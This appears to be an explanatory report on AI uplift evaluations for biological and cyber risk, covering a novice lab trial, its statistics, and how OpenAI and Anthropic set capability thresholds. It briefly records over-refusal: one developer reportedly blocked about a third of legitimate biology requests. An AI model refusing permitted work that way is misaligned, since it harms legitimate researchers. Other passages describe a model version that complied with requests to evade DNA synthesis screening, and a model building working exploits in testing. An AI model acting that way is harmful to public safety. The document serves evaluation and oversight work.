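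For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also asked some of its research fellows, who had scientific training but were not weapons specialists, to attempt a harmful design. The model contributed substantially, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the protocols and logistics. The fellows found that they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask questions that drew out useful information.

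Across these exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In the formula's terms, r is higher for experts, so they may produce more accurate plans than novices using the same model. Anthropic's 2026 trials mostly involved people with doctorates, and Zhang and colleagues' novices used models from 2025, so neither shows how much the newest models help a complete beginner.

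## A randomised trial in a working laboratory

Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may fail to carry out even a good written plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help with the physical work. In summer 2025 they gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

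Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial, which the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio helped to fund. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Earlier public studies of hands-on work were pilots with at most ten participants, or covered only short tasks.

### How the trial worked

No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The laboratory was open to each participant for 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours), and on average they attended 37 sessions.

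Participants attempted five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Cell culture, cloning and virus production made up the core sequence of tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

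The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters switched off. These models included o3, which had outscored most virologists on VCT. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups, so the course could not have caused a difference between them. The internet group could read discussion forums but not post in them, and the network blocked AI tools. Four of its 76 members later admitted to occasionally using AI, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

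Hong and colleagues preregistered the trial, publicly recording its main outcome and method before it began. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to groups. The scientists who judged the samples saw only codes, and the two couriers who knew the groups took no part in the judging. Participants knew whether they had a model, as in the written trials.

The team made two changes to its plan before it learned who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour either side. It replaced the planned statistical test with one that suits small numbers of successes. It also lowered the pass mark for virus production, because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark.

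### Results by task

The next table counts everyone who was assigned to a group, including the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

| Task | Internet only | With models | P (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |
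| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |

P is the probability of a result at least this favourable to models if models made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is below 0.05. None of these results meets that threshold, though cell culture comes closest.

The model group did better on four of the five tasks but slightly worse on the core sequence, because of how a few people did at cloning. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who produced virus needed only to succeed at cloning to complete the sequence. Nine people in the internet group produced virus, and five of them also succeeded at cloning. In the model group, 14 produced virus, but only four of them succeeded at cloning. If two more of those 14 had done so, the model group would have led by 7.8%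 to 6.6%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result like this.

### Planned and unplanned analyses

Hong and colleagues report some analyses they chose in advance and some they chose after seeing the data. Those chosen in advance are stronger evidence, because researchers who try enough analyses will usually find an apparent effect by chance.

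| Analysis | Status | Result for the model group |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the core sequence | Planned, main outcome | 0.79 times the internet group's rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completing each later task | Planned, secondary | No significant difference |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | Planned, supporting | 79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025 |
| Time to success in cell culture | Planned, exploratory | About six days sooner, P = 0.02 |
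| Reaching a milestone partway through a task | Planned, partial outcome | Higher on three of four tasks, none significant |
| Pooling all five tasks | Post hoc | 1.42 times the success rate (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |
| Progress through 22 smaller steps | Exploratory | Ahead at 21 |

The significant results for cell culture deserve some caution. The team tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If models had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one P below 0.05 would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). Analysing only regular attenders also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because the dropouts from one group may have differed from those from the other. But the gain appears in the success rate, the time taken and the number of attempts (a median of three against four), so it is probably real.

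The pooled estimate comes from a statistical model that treats each person's chance of success on a task, p, as

log(p / (1 − p)) = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI models on that task.

The statistical model assumes that the effects on different tasks are similar, so its estimate for a task with few successes also uses results from the others. Hong and colleagues used it to predict the effect on a typical new task of the same kind, a 1.42-fold increase. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that the true figure has a 95% probability of lying in that range if the statistical model is right. The probability of any benefit is about 86%. For the core sequence, the observed ratio was below 1, but the same method gives 1.32 because it draws on the other tasks where the model group did better. Whether this estimate is more accurate than the observed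 ratio depends on how alike the tasks are, and five tasks are too few to tell.

The count of 21 steps out of 22 is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A group that starts more tasks will therefore tend to lead at every step that follows. A second analysis avoids this problem by measuring how far each person got. In that analysis, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

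### What a trial of this size could detect

When Hong and colleagues planned the trial, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. With about 75 people in each group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks were much harder for novices than pilot tests had suggested, and so few people succeeded that the trial could detect only very large effects.

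The size of a detectable effect follows from the standard error of the difference between the groups,

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ),

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without models, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. In a one-sided test, the observed gap must be at least about 1.64 standard errors to count as significant. Since luck can make the observed gap smaller than the true one, the true gap has to be about 2.49 standard errors for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 6.6% succeed without models, that happens when about 20% succeed with them. The standard error is then 5.4 points, and 2.49 × 5.4 equals the gap of 13.4 points. The exact test that the team used is stricter and would need about 22%.

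The trial could reliably detect an effect only if models tripled the success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean about 12% of participants succeeding with models.

If models make novices 1.42 times as likely to complete the sequence, as the pooled estimate suggests for a typical task, the success rate would rise from 6.6% to 9.3%. A trial of this size would fail to detect that improvement about 85% of the time. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting it would need about 1,200 people in each group.

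A finding of "no significant difference" therefore does not show that there was no effect. The interval for the main outcome allows for models having cut the success rate by three-quarters or raised it to about 17%. To show that models made practically no difference, a trial would need a narrow interval around a ratio of 1.

The trial does provide good evidence against a very large effect. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the result before it was known. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with models. If the true rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 participants would have been about one in a million.

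The 17 virologists, who were experts in the subject, made the worst forecasts, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 8% and 16%. The virologists were too optimistic about novices in general, not just about AI. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but with only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups is uncertain.

### Why people gained more on paper than in the laboratory

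In Zhang and colleagues' trial, novices with models answered about 3.5 times as many written questions correctly as those without. The contrast with the laboratory is partly due to how the two trials measured success. The written test was scored by question, while the main laboratory outcome counted only people who completed three difficult tasks. In cell culture, the ratio also could not have exceeded about 1.8, because 55% of the internet group succeeded.

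But measurement can't explain the whole contrast. In virus production, 12% of the internet group succeeded, so a 3.5-fold gain would have meant about 41% success with models. The actual figure was 18%, and the upper limit of the 95% interval for the ratio was 3.3. For cloning, the upper limit was 1.7. The 2025 models almost certainly helped less on these tasks than on written questions.

#### Wrong advice about cloning

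Hong and colleagues' transcripts show that participants easily got step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models. For cloning, the models had to compare DNA sequences and recommend specific materials, and they often made mistakes in both. The model group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

A later study found that bad advice did more damage than the original analysis suggested. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND went through the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. According to the original data, 60 people in the group had requested cloning materials and 56 had requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of the others had failed at the lab work itself. But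 many of the 56 had requested extra pieces of DNA along with the correct ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong pieces.

| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By the original count, 21% of the people with the correct materials succeeded (12 of 56). By the new count, 41% of those whose approach could have worked succeeded (12 of 29). If everyone who requested materials had used a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12, or 32% of the group. That estimate is optimistic, because people who chose correctly were probably better at lab work too. The 41% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about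 26% to 59%.

Choosing the DNA pieces needs no manual skill, since it can be done entirely on a computer. Model errors have the most direct support of any explanation for the small effect in the laboratory, and they also seem the most likely to disappear. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and handle badly written prompts better.

#### Poor use of the models

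People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, though some hardly used the models. Forty percent of the group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment.

If poor use were the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better, but Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Heavy use also isn't necessarily skilful, since someone may send more prompts because their experiment keeps failing.

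The surveys suggest that the model group found the models disappointing. Between the second and eighth weeks, this group became less convinced that models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the model group's disappointment probably came from the models rather than the difficulty of the work.

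#### Too little time

Time limits also mattered. Hong and colleagues estimate that half of the internet group had succeeded at cell culture by day 45, and the observation period for that task was about 53 days. Anyone who succeeded at the median time had about a week left for virus production. The median in the model group was 31 days, which left about three weeks. Participants could work on cloning in the meantime, but the RNA measurement task became available only after more than half of the sessions had passed.

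With more time, the model group's lead in the intermediate steps might have become a lead in completed tasks, or the internet group might have caught up. The trial can't show which would have happened, because it stopped while many people were still partway through.

### How much depends on manual skill

Sceptics of AI's danger often argue that laboratory work depends on somatic tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, writes that delicate procedures rely on memory in the muscles and senses, which people learn from mentors rather than from reading. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that some routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so security policy should not rely on people's inexperience as a safeguard.

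The trial gives some support to both sides. Cell culture requires careful handling and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and biologists usually learn it from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it hard. Yet 55% of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or an AI model, which suggests that many people can learn basic manual skills in a few weeks from videos and practice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how a careful worker moves, which is hard to describe in text.

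Cell culture was also the task on which models helped most clearly. It depends heavily on manual skill, so if models could not help people overcome a lack of that skill, they should have helped least there. Perhaps the models gave people a sound procedure and explained their failures, and people gained the manual skill through repetition.

About 94% of all participants failed to complete the core sequence. More than half of the participants who used a workable approach to cloning still failed, and manual errors may explain many of those failures. People who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but neither prior biology experience nor prior experience with language models predicted success.

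### Would a real attacker do better or worse?

The researchers supplied a safe, fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They also gave participants ready-made DNA for virus production, so those who failed at cloning could still attempt that task. Nobody had to connect the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a novice who passed every task could set up a laboratory and complete such a project alone. The participants may also have been more able than most people, since those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with a population average of 100.

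The importance of the stocked laboratory is disputed. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the guest argues that access to materials and technology has never been the main barrier to biological weapons. She draws on an oral history project about the American and Soviet programmes, and thinks that analysts who focus on access neglect know-how. If she is right, supplying a laboratory removed less of the difficulty than it seems, and the trial tested the part that matters most. In any case, a supplied laboratory would make both groups more successful, so it affects the success rates more than the comparison between them. The comparison would be misleading only if models were much better, or much worse, at helping with the stages the trial left out than with the tasks it included.

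Other features of the trial may have made people less successful than a determined attacker would be. Participants worked alone for four hours a day and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. Their hourly pay and bonus for completing the protocol were a modest incentive. An attacker could spend a year on the project, recruit a trained partner or become much more skilled at using AI.

The trial also used the models available in mid-2025. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, so neither had much chance to affect the results. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds in a METR article (2026) that outsiders may need months to develop tools that make a new model more useful. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial is best understood as a baseline for models released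 since, and its clearest lasting result is how rarely novices succeed without AI.

### Evidence since the trial

No comparable trial with newer models or with experienced scientists as participants seems to have been published by early December 2026. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work.

Some newer work tests models in a laboratory without comparing groups of people. OpenAI, working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, had GPT-5 improve the efficiency of a cloning procedure over several rounds of experiments. This shows what a model can contribute when someone runs the experiments and reports the results accurately, but not whether a beginner would do better with the model than without it. There is also some evidence about working scientists, though not from a trial. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research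 but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

Trials are scarce partly because they take so long. According to METR, a team of four worked on this one for more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, and letting the same participants use an additional model would have cost little. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. He also wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, which will be harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

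Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters gave a median forecast of 7% success with models in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These may be too low, because the forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the failure in cloning came from bad advice.

If the forecasts are right, repeating the trial at the same size would almost certainly show no significant difference again. A more sensitive trial could use an outcome that more people achieve. With cell culture as the main outcome, a trial of 153 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 55% to about 74%, an increase of about a third. With the core sequence as the main outcome, the rate would have to triple for the same chance of detection. However, success at cell culture is much weaker evidence that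 someone could complete a whole project.

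## How developers turn test results into risk decisions

Laboratory trials such as the one by Hong and colleagues take a year or more, while a developer may have only weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Developers therefore rely mostly on quicker tests. They compare the scores with thresholds, ask experts to interpret the results, and decide which safeguards the model needs.

### Ruling a danger out or in

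A threshold is most useful when a model scores below it. If the evaluators tried hard to raise the score, a low score is strong evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model has it.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Let q be the evaluator's estimate, before the test, of the chance that a model is dangerous. Let s be the chance that a dangerous model would score above the threshold, and f the chance that a harmless one would. Then

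chance of danger after a low score = q(1 − s) / [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

chance of danger after a high score = qs / [qs + (1 − q)f].

The next table uses invented figures, with q = 20%.

| Test | Dangerous models above threshold (s) | Harmless models above threshold (f) | Chance of danger after a low score | Chance of danger after a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test, good elicitation | 95% | 50% | 2% | 32% |
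| Same test, poor elicitation | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Saturated test | 100% | 100% | No model scores low | 20% |

If a model starts with a 20% chance of being dangerous, a low score under good elicitation cuts that chance to 2%, while a high score raises it to only about 30%. Under poor elicitation, a low score is much less reassuring because a dangerous model might also score low. On the saturated test, every model scores high, so the chance stays at 20%.

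A test can stop being useful for ruling out danger well before it is saturated. OpenAI's threshold for VCT is 31%, and leading models now score more than 55%. VCT still separates stronger models from weaker ones, but a new leading model is almost certain to exceed the threshold, so developers learn very little when it does. OpenAI could raise the threshold, but some models have already outperformed every expert in the baseline, which leaves no higher human score to base a new threshold on.

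Saturation can also hide progress from developers. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On virology questions with a single right answer, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. When SecureBio later tested both models in its harder all-or-nothing format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format may have reached its ceiling.

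### What eight developers reported in 2025

In June 2025, Ho and Berg reviewed how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench, and WMDP.

Ho and Berg consider VCT substantially more informative about real risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it tests practical knowledge that people can't easily look up. LAB-Bench covers general biology from published sources. Its protocol questions contain artificial errors, and a real user could consult the correct protocol instead. WMDP's questions reminded them of a science quiz. VCT was also the only one of the three not yet largely saturated.

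Many of the other tests were impossible to interpret from the published descriptions. For instance, in its trial of written plans for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for total uplift at five times the score of people with only the internet. That group scored 25%, so the threshold would be 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, and Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores.

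The amount of testing also varied widely. Anthropic reported ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta reported less, and Ho and Berg found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Each developer used its own private tests, so outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would do on another's. Ho and Berg concluded that the evidence neither showed nor ruled out that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards.

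Some of these gaps have since narrowed. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) publishes its WMDP and VCT scores. SecureBio's dashboard shows how models from nine companies score on the same biology tests. Hong and colleagues have run the kind of physical trial that Ho and Berg called for, although it was too small to rule out a moderate effect. But benchmarks have become less useful for ruling out danger, because models have surpassed nearly all the expert baselines.

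### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

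As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer, as High in 2025 without definitive evidence that it could help a novice in this way. In July 2026, OpenAI made the same decision for all three GPT-5.6 models. They scored above the thresholds on three of four troubleshooting tests, but OpenAI suspected that two of those three, Tacit Knowledge and TroubleshootingBench, were saturated.

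Without the two suspect tests, one result remains above its threshold (VCT) and one below (ProtocolQA). Neither is strong evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, also scored above the VCT threshold, and ProtocolQA comes from the benchmark whose artificial errors Ho and Berg criticised. OpenAI has not said how many tests a model must pass to count as High, so readers can't tell whether two out of four would have been enough.

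The decision makes more sense as a comparison of costs. If p is the chance that a model is dangerous, L the harm that safeguards would prevent and C the cost of the safeguards, a developer should apply them when

p × L > C.

If the harm is 100 times the cost C of safeguards, a 1% chance of danger is enough to justify them. Even the 2% chance that remains after a low score in the first row of the table would therefore be enough. OpenAI doesn't present its decision as a calculation, but this reasoning explains why a developer might act on weak evidence. Legitimate researchers bear part of the cost, however. Mahato found that Anthropic blocked about a third of legitimate biology requests to two Claude models.

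OpenAI uses biology tests as indicators for both biology and chemistry, without relying on a separate chemistry test, because biological threats could be more severe. This is cautious when the result is High, since chemistry then gets the same safeguards. Using the tests to rule out the Critical level is less cautious, because a model could be poor at designing proteins and still be very good at chemistry.

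#### Why GPT-5.6 was not Critical

To decide whether GPT-5.6 was Critical, OpenAI looked at the design of new pathogens, which it believes is an important bottleneck. It used three tests of protein and DNA design as proxies for this ability, and Sol scored below the threshold on all of them. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat any of the three models as Critical.

Scores below the thresholds are evidence that a model isn't dangerous only if a dangerous model would almost certainly have scored above them. A high threshold makes that less likely, which weakens the argument. For two of the tests, OpenAI consulted 20 independent experts and its own specialists, and set demanding thresholds of 30% success at picking out the protein that binds and a 90% win rate against Ledidi, a free program for designing DNA. OpenAI reasons that errors compound over many steps, so one unreliable step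 can hold back a whole project.

That is a good reason to doubt that a model could finish a project alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a model could help an expert, who can test its suggestions, discard the failures and try again. A model that can't beat Ledidi may also be able to run it for someone.

#### The tests for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

When OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model again passed three of the four troubleshooting thresholds, and OpenAI again treated it as High. OpenAI also replaced two of the three design tests. One had leaked a clue to the answer. The other, the DNA test, scored designs using another AI system's predictions, so a higher score might only mean that a model had learned to copy that system's mistakes.

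The new set has four tests. In the table, Astra's score is the better of the ordinary and helpful-only versions where OpenAI reported both.

| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus shell package DNA | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How viruses interact with host cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
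| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | – | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra reached none of the thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical. For each of the three new tests, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" and that it consulted 14 outside experts. It expects to change both the methods and the thresholds.

Replacing tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. Only the first test in the table also counted towards the GPT-5.6 decision, and its scores have barely moved. On the human protein test, Astra gained 0.10 over a model released eight weeks earlier. Two more gains of that size at the same pace would reach the threshold by the end of 2026, though two models are far too few for a forecast. Evaluators therefore need to run the same test on several generations of models.

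OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated both models High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists "informational assessments" separately from the tests for the High and Critical levels.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three new tests of skills beyond design. In Bio-Probe, which is based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent new methods for computational biology, which are graded for accuracy and novelty. In the third test, from Sequitur Research, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms.

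These tests fill a gap in the earlier argument. The definition of Critical includes completing the whole engineering cycle without people, and a model's ability to predict the effects of mutations is little evidence that it can do this. But all three tests are exploratory, and Bio-Probe has only 21 results. If a model judged 70% of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

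### Direct evidence in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, evaluators can often test a dangerous ability directly, because a model can attack real software on an isolated computer without harming anyone. OpenAI rates a model Critical in this field if it can, without human help, build working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

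OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.6 by giving Sol, one of the family's three models, a large computing budget to attack widely used, well-protected software. Sol found credible flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete attack. OpenAI extended the conclusion to the other two models, Terra and Luna, because they were weaker on other hacking tests.

OpenAI later announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in cybersecurity, a level it had not assigned to any earlier model. The Astra card says that Astra meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and the core of an operating system without guiding its research. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the test copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra adapted its attack to the public release in another 12 hours. It broke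 into the operating system within 12 hours.

Even this evidence required judgement, because the definition refers to "many" systems but OpenAI describes two. The security company Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. But the evidence shows the ability directly, whereas evaluators in biology still have to infer the danger from proxies.

### Anthropic's growing reliance on expert judgement

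Anthropic also uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. At CB-1, a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create or obtain known weapons and deploy them. At CB-2, it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel weapon.

Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 concerned known weapons. The company made that decision under an earlier policy, which called the stronger safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Ho and Berg, Claude 3 Opus, released the year before, had not met even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biology.

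Anthropic now treats several of its models, including Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1. Another high score on a test of troubleshooting or published facts therefore can't change its decision about them. Anthropic must still judge whether a model has reached CB-2, for which there are few benchmarks. In its trial of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had a numerical guide, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures per protocol. By September, its decision on Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgement, its ideas and the reliability of its technical advice. The experts found it lacking in all three, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

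The published evidence supports that conclusion, since reviewers found large gaps in the plans people made with the model. But it comes from few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some exercises, and only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. If a quarter of qualified experts would judge that a model had reached CB-2, a panel of three would include none of them 42% of the time (0.75³), compared with 6% for a panel of ten.

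Experts can notice problems that a benchmark might miss, such as a plan that ignores logistics or an impressive idea that would never work, and their assessments have no maximum score set by an answer key. But expert judgement is slow, and its results are hard to compare between models when the experts and tasks change. Anthropic's newer safety policy also doesn't specify in advance which results would determine its decision, so readers can't tell what the experts would have had to find in Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic to decide differently.

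Anthropic has some automated tests for CB-2, but it seems to have introduced none between late May 2026 and the release of Mythos 5.1. One of the tests involves designing RNA sequences. Human participants get two to three hours, while the model gets two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. A million tokens costs about $50 at the price of Fable 5.1, a closely related model. A specialist paid $150 to $250 an hour would cost $300 to $750 for the same task.

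Anthropic may not have underestimated the model by using a smaller token budget, because the model works faster than a person and might gain nothing from more tokens. Anthropic could check by testing the model at several budgets and publishing the scores, as OpenAI does for different levels of reasoning effort.

### Would the tests catch a sudden advance?

In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

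Recent cybersecurity results support this doubt. In July, Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, or slightly better. Eight weeks later, OpenAI released Astra, which improved on Sol by more than that trend suggested. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on Irregular's test of real products, compared with 34 for Sol. On a new OpenAI test with 22 targets, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one.

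OpenAI detected this advance before it released Astra to the public, but the tests measured a model that already existed, so they left little time to prepare. Late detection matters even before release, because a developer's own staff use new models. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for internal use of a model like Astra, and the company paused some internal work until it met that requirement.

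A sudden advance in biology could be harder to recognise. It might become clear that a model had crossed CB-2 only during a long project with a skilled team, which takes weeks to arrange and longer to judge. Developers could get an earlier warning by running automated tests on partly trained models, but only if the tests measured an ability that CB-2 requires and scores still had room to rise.

### Assessment by outsiders

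Ho and Berg point out that developers have an incentive to test too little or to report less danger than they find, because finding danger can slow a release. They suggest readers might put more trust in tests by government institutes and independent groups.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how an outside group can contribute to a developer's testing. SecureBio received several versions of the model on October 26, including one with no biological safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's best performance, but SecureBio chose its own methods. It sent OpenAI its first findings after four days and a final report on November 13, four days before the release.

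SecureBio found mixed changes in the model's ability, but no clear jump. The model's first version scored about 61% on VCT, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, but it scored lower than earlier models on the Molecular Biology and World-Class Biology tests. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision to keep the model at the High level, though the question tests don't directly measure what the Critical level requires.

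The most important finding was that an early version with the separate biology filters switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test on evading DNA synthesis screening. Earlier models tested in the same way had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused such requests throughout, so the filters would probably have stopped them in the released product. The model's own refusals still matter in case someone gets past the filters.

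For Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside groups a near-final version to test for other risks, such as how the model acts on its own. An outside check of the chemical and biological risks would have been especially useful because the decision depended so heavily on judgement. Reviewers who had read the experts' full comments could have said whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

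Outside testing is also limited, because the developer decides who gets access, when, and to which version. SecureBio had less than three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for question tests and some agentic tests but far too little for a trial with novices.

### What model reports disclose

McCaslin and colleagues proposed the STREAM standard, a checklist of what readers need to know to judge a chemical or biological benchmark result. Its 28 criteria cover six subjects: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's results, the human baseline, and the developer's interpretation.

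*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the STREAM checklist to three model reports from spring 2025. For most tests, two analysts separately compared the report with the checklist, then resolved their disagreements with the help of a third. They also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

| Report | An example of what it included | An example of what it omitted |
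|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | How OpenAI had changed the ProtocolQA questions | Labelled margins of error for the virology test |
| Claude Opus 4 | A threshold for each test | A sample question from a private test of 33 questions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Labelled margins of error for the virology test | Scores of human experts |

Google DeepMind compared the Gemini model only with earlier Gemini models and gave no expert scores, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were high. When the analysts added expert scores from other publications, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and possibly level on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who answered the questions in a harder format than the model did.

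At least one report fully or partly met each of 16 criteria, out of 23 in total, so developers could improve by copying one another. No report met any of the other seven. None gave a sample question or full details of elicitation, and none stated what evidence would have led the developer to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most for risk decisions, because a developer that doesn't say in advance what would count as dangerous can explain away a high score.

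The study has limitations. All three of its authors had helped write STREAM, and the reports came out before the standard did, so the companies could not have followed it. Meeting more criteria also doesn't make a test better, since a report could describe a saturated quiz in perfect detail.

#### Openness and its hazards

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details. A sample question might contain hazardous information, a description of elicitation might show others how to get more out of a model, and published questions can end up in training data. But according to the study, a developer can black out sensitive words, and one sample question causes little contamination.

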